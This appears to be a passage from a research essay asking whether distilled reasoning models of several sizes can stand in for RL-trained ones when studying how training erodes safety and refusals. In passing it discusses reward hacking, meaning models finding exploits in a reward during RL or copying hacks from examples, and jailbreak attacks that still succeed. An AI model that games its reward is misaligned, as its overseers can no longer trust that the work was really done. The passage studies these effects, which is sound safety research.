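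The results in *Speculative Thinking* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) seem to contradict this, but they average over all answers, while Laber and colleagues counted only correct ones. On AIME problems, the distilled 1.5B model wrote 17,800 tokens on average and the 32B wrote 12,274. Wrong answers were much longer than correct ones at every size, and the 1.5B model got 74% of the problems wrong.

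The formula could help researchers design safety tests, though neither result measures safety. If p0 and p∞ are the same at every size, as they roughly were for addition, models with the same n/ν succeed equally often. An experimenter studying whether written reasoning is easy to monitor could give lists of 26 numbers to the 1.5B model and lists of 364 to the 70B model, so that the task is equally hard for both.

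### The case for using distilled models

Every distilled model was trained on the same examples, so even the 1.5B model learned from worked solutions to problems it could never have solved itself. GRPO can't ensure that models of every size learn from the same problems, because a small model that fails every attempt at a problem gets no gradient from the reward.

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) argues that distillation takes less compute than RL and often works better for small models. It also describes RL as prone to instability in long runs. In early experiments with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek found that RL brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that answers became repetitive as they grew longer.

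DeepSeek compared the two methods directly on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with RL for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 answers per step.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The RL run involved at least 5.1 million answers. If they were as long on average as the distillation examples, the RL took about 3.5 to 5 times as much compute as the distillation. This estimate counts 10 operations per parameter for each RL token and 6 for each distillation token. It leaves out the compute DeepSeek had already used to train the teacher.

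Another argument is that distillation should vary less between seeds, because no run depends on finding an exploit by chance. This is plausible for reward hacking, but imitation also introduces random variation, as the Greek reasoning runs showed. DeepSeek released only one distilled model per size, so nobody can tell how much its scores would change with another seed.

### The case against

Distilling every size on the same examples also removes one of the main ways size affects RL. In Tan and colleagues' maths experiments, RL barely changed the smallest models. Distillation changed even the 1.5B model a great deal, raising its AIME score to 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's. If models lose more safety when training changes them more, distilled models will overstate how much safety small models lose through RL.

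Distilled models also copy the teacher's reasoning patterns. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned models such as the distilled 7B on safe answers from R1 and the reasoning behind them, but attacks on the fine-tuned models still often succeeded. The paper traces this to five risky patterns in the reasoning, including a lack of safety awareness. Although all the final answers were safe, removing every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data. A model that learns by RL from its own attempts may also develop risky patterns, but they may differ from R1's.

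The student's training is also off-policy, so it learns even from examples it would have been unlikely to write itself. The safety buffer proposed by Eshuijs and colleagues therefore can't protect it.

On-policy distillation, which was part of Qwen3-8B's training, avoids this drawback. The student writes the answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Models trained this way might be closer substitutes for RL-trained ones, though they still learn to match the teacher rather than to maximize a reward.

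Small models may also learn the form of reasoning without the skill. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* cites an argument that the structure of the examples may matter more than whether they are correct. Yang and colleagues found that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" were far more common in the distilled models' wrong answers than in their correct ones. This was particularly true of the smaller models, which often kept reconsidering without finding their mistakes. Harder problems could explain part of this, since any model may hesitate more when it is stuck. But a small student could similarly learn to write a careful-sounding paragraph about risk that has little effect on its answer.

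### Both methods from the same starting model

The best check on all these arguments is to train one copy of a model by distillation and another by RL, then compare their safety. DeepSeek's 32B pair would suit this well, but the published comparison of the two models covers only ability.

Cho and colleagues provide the closest comparison. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, maths RL increased harmful answers much less than training the model to imitate reasoning did. When they pooled before-and-after differences across starting models, recipes and sizes, imitation produced a statistically significant increase in harm, but RL did not.

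The pooled RL result is weak evidence that RL doesn't change how safe a safety-trained model is, because it includes the maths model, which was not very safe before RL. Pooling the sizes also hides whether the gap between the two methods grows or shrinks as models get larger.

Elcock and colleagues found the same contrast in smaller models. Jia and colleagues also compared the methods, but only as ways to repair a distilled model's safety.

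This suggests that using distilled models as stand-ins overestimates the harm that reasoning RL does to refusals. There is no good evidence that the overestimate is the same at every size, and the fact that small and large students were trained equally is a reason to doubt it. Differences between sizes in distilled models therefore may not carry over to RL.

### What a distilled ladder can answer

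Testing distilled models of several sizes can tell the people who run them how safe those particular models are. It can also show whether the same safety training works equally well at different sizes. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all six models on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples. Average recognition of risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, and refusals rose from 59.4% to 66.9%. The 1.5B model's recognition improved least, by 5.3 points. Because the models before fine-tuning are known exactly, these changes measure the effect of the safety training. However, the six models were built from a mix of starting models, so differences between their results are hard to attribute to size.

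A set of distilled models of different sizes could also isolate the effect of size on imitation if the starting models were better chosen. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* reproduces the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's 7B model using 350,000 public examples. Researchers could train the general Qwen2.5 base model of every size on those examples. The s1.1 models already offer a smaller version of this, with three sizes that all start from Qwen2.5-Instruct.

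Even a perfect series of distilled models of different sizes can't show how reward hacking develops, because their training contains no reward to exploit. A student model can copy a hack from its training examples, but this doesn't show how soon it would have found the hack on its own. The series also can't show the effects of a drift penalty, the number of answers per group, or more RL steps.

For those questions, distilled models are more useful as starting points for RL than as substitutes for RL-trained models. An experimenter can run RL on each of them and measure the change directly, as DeepScaleR did for ability at 1.5B parameters. But these models have already imitated a teacher and may have lost much of their tendency to refuse, so the result could easily understate what the same RL would do to a model with its safety training intact.
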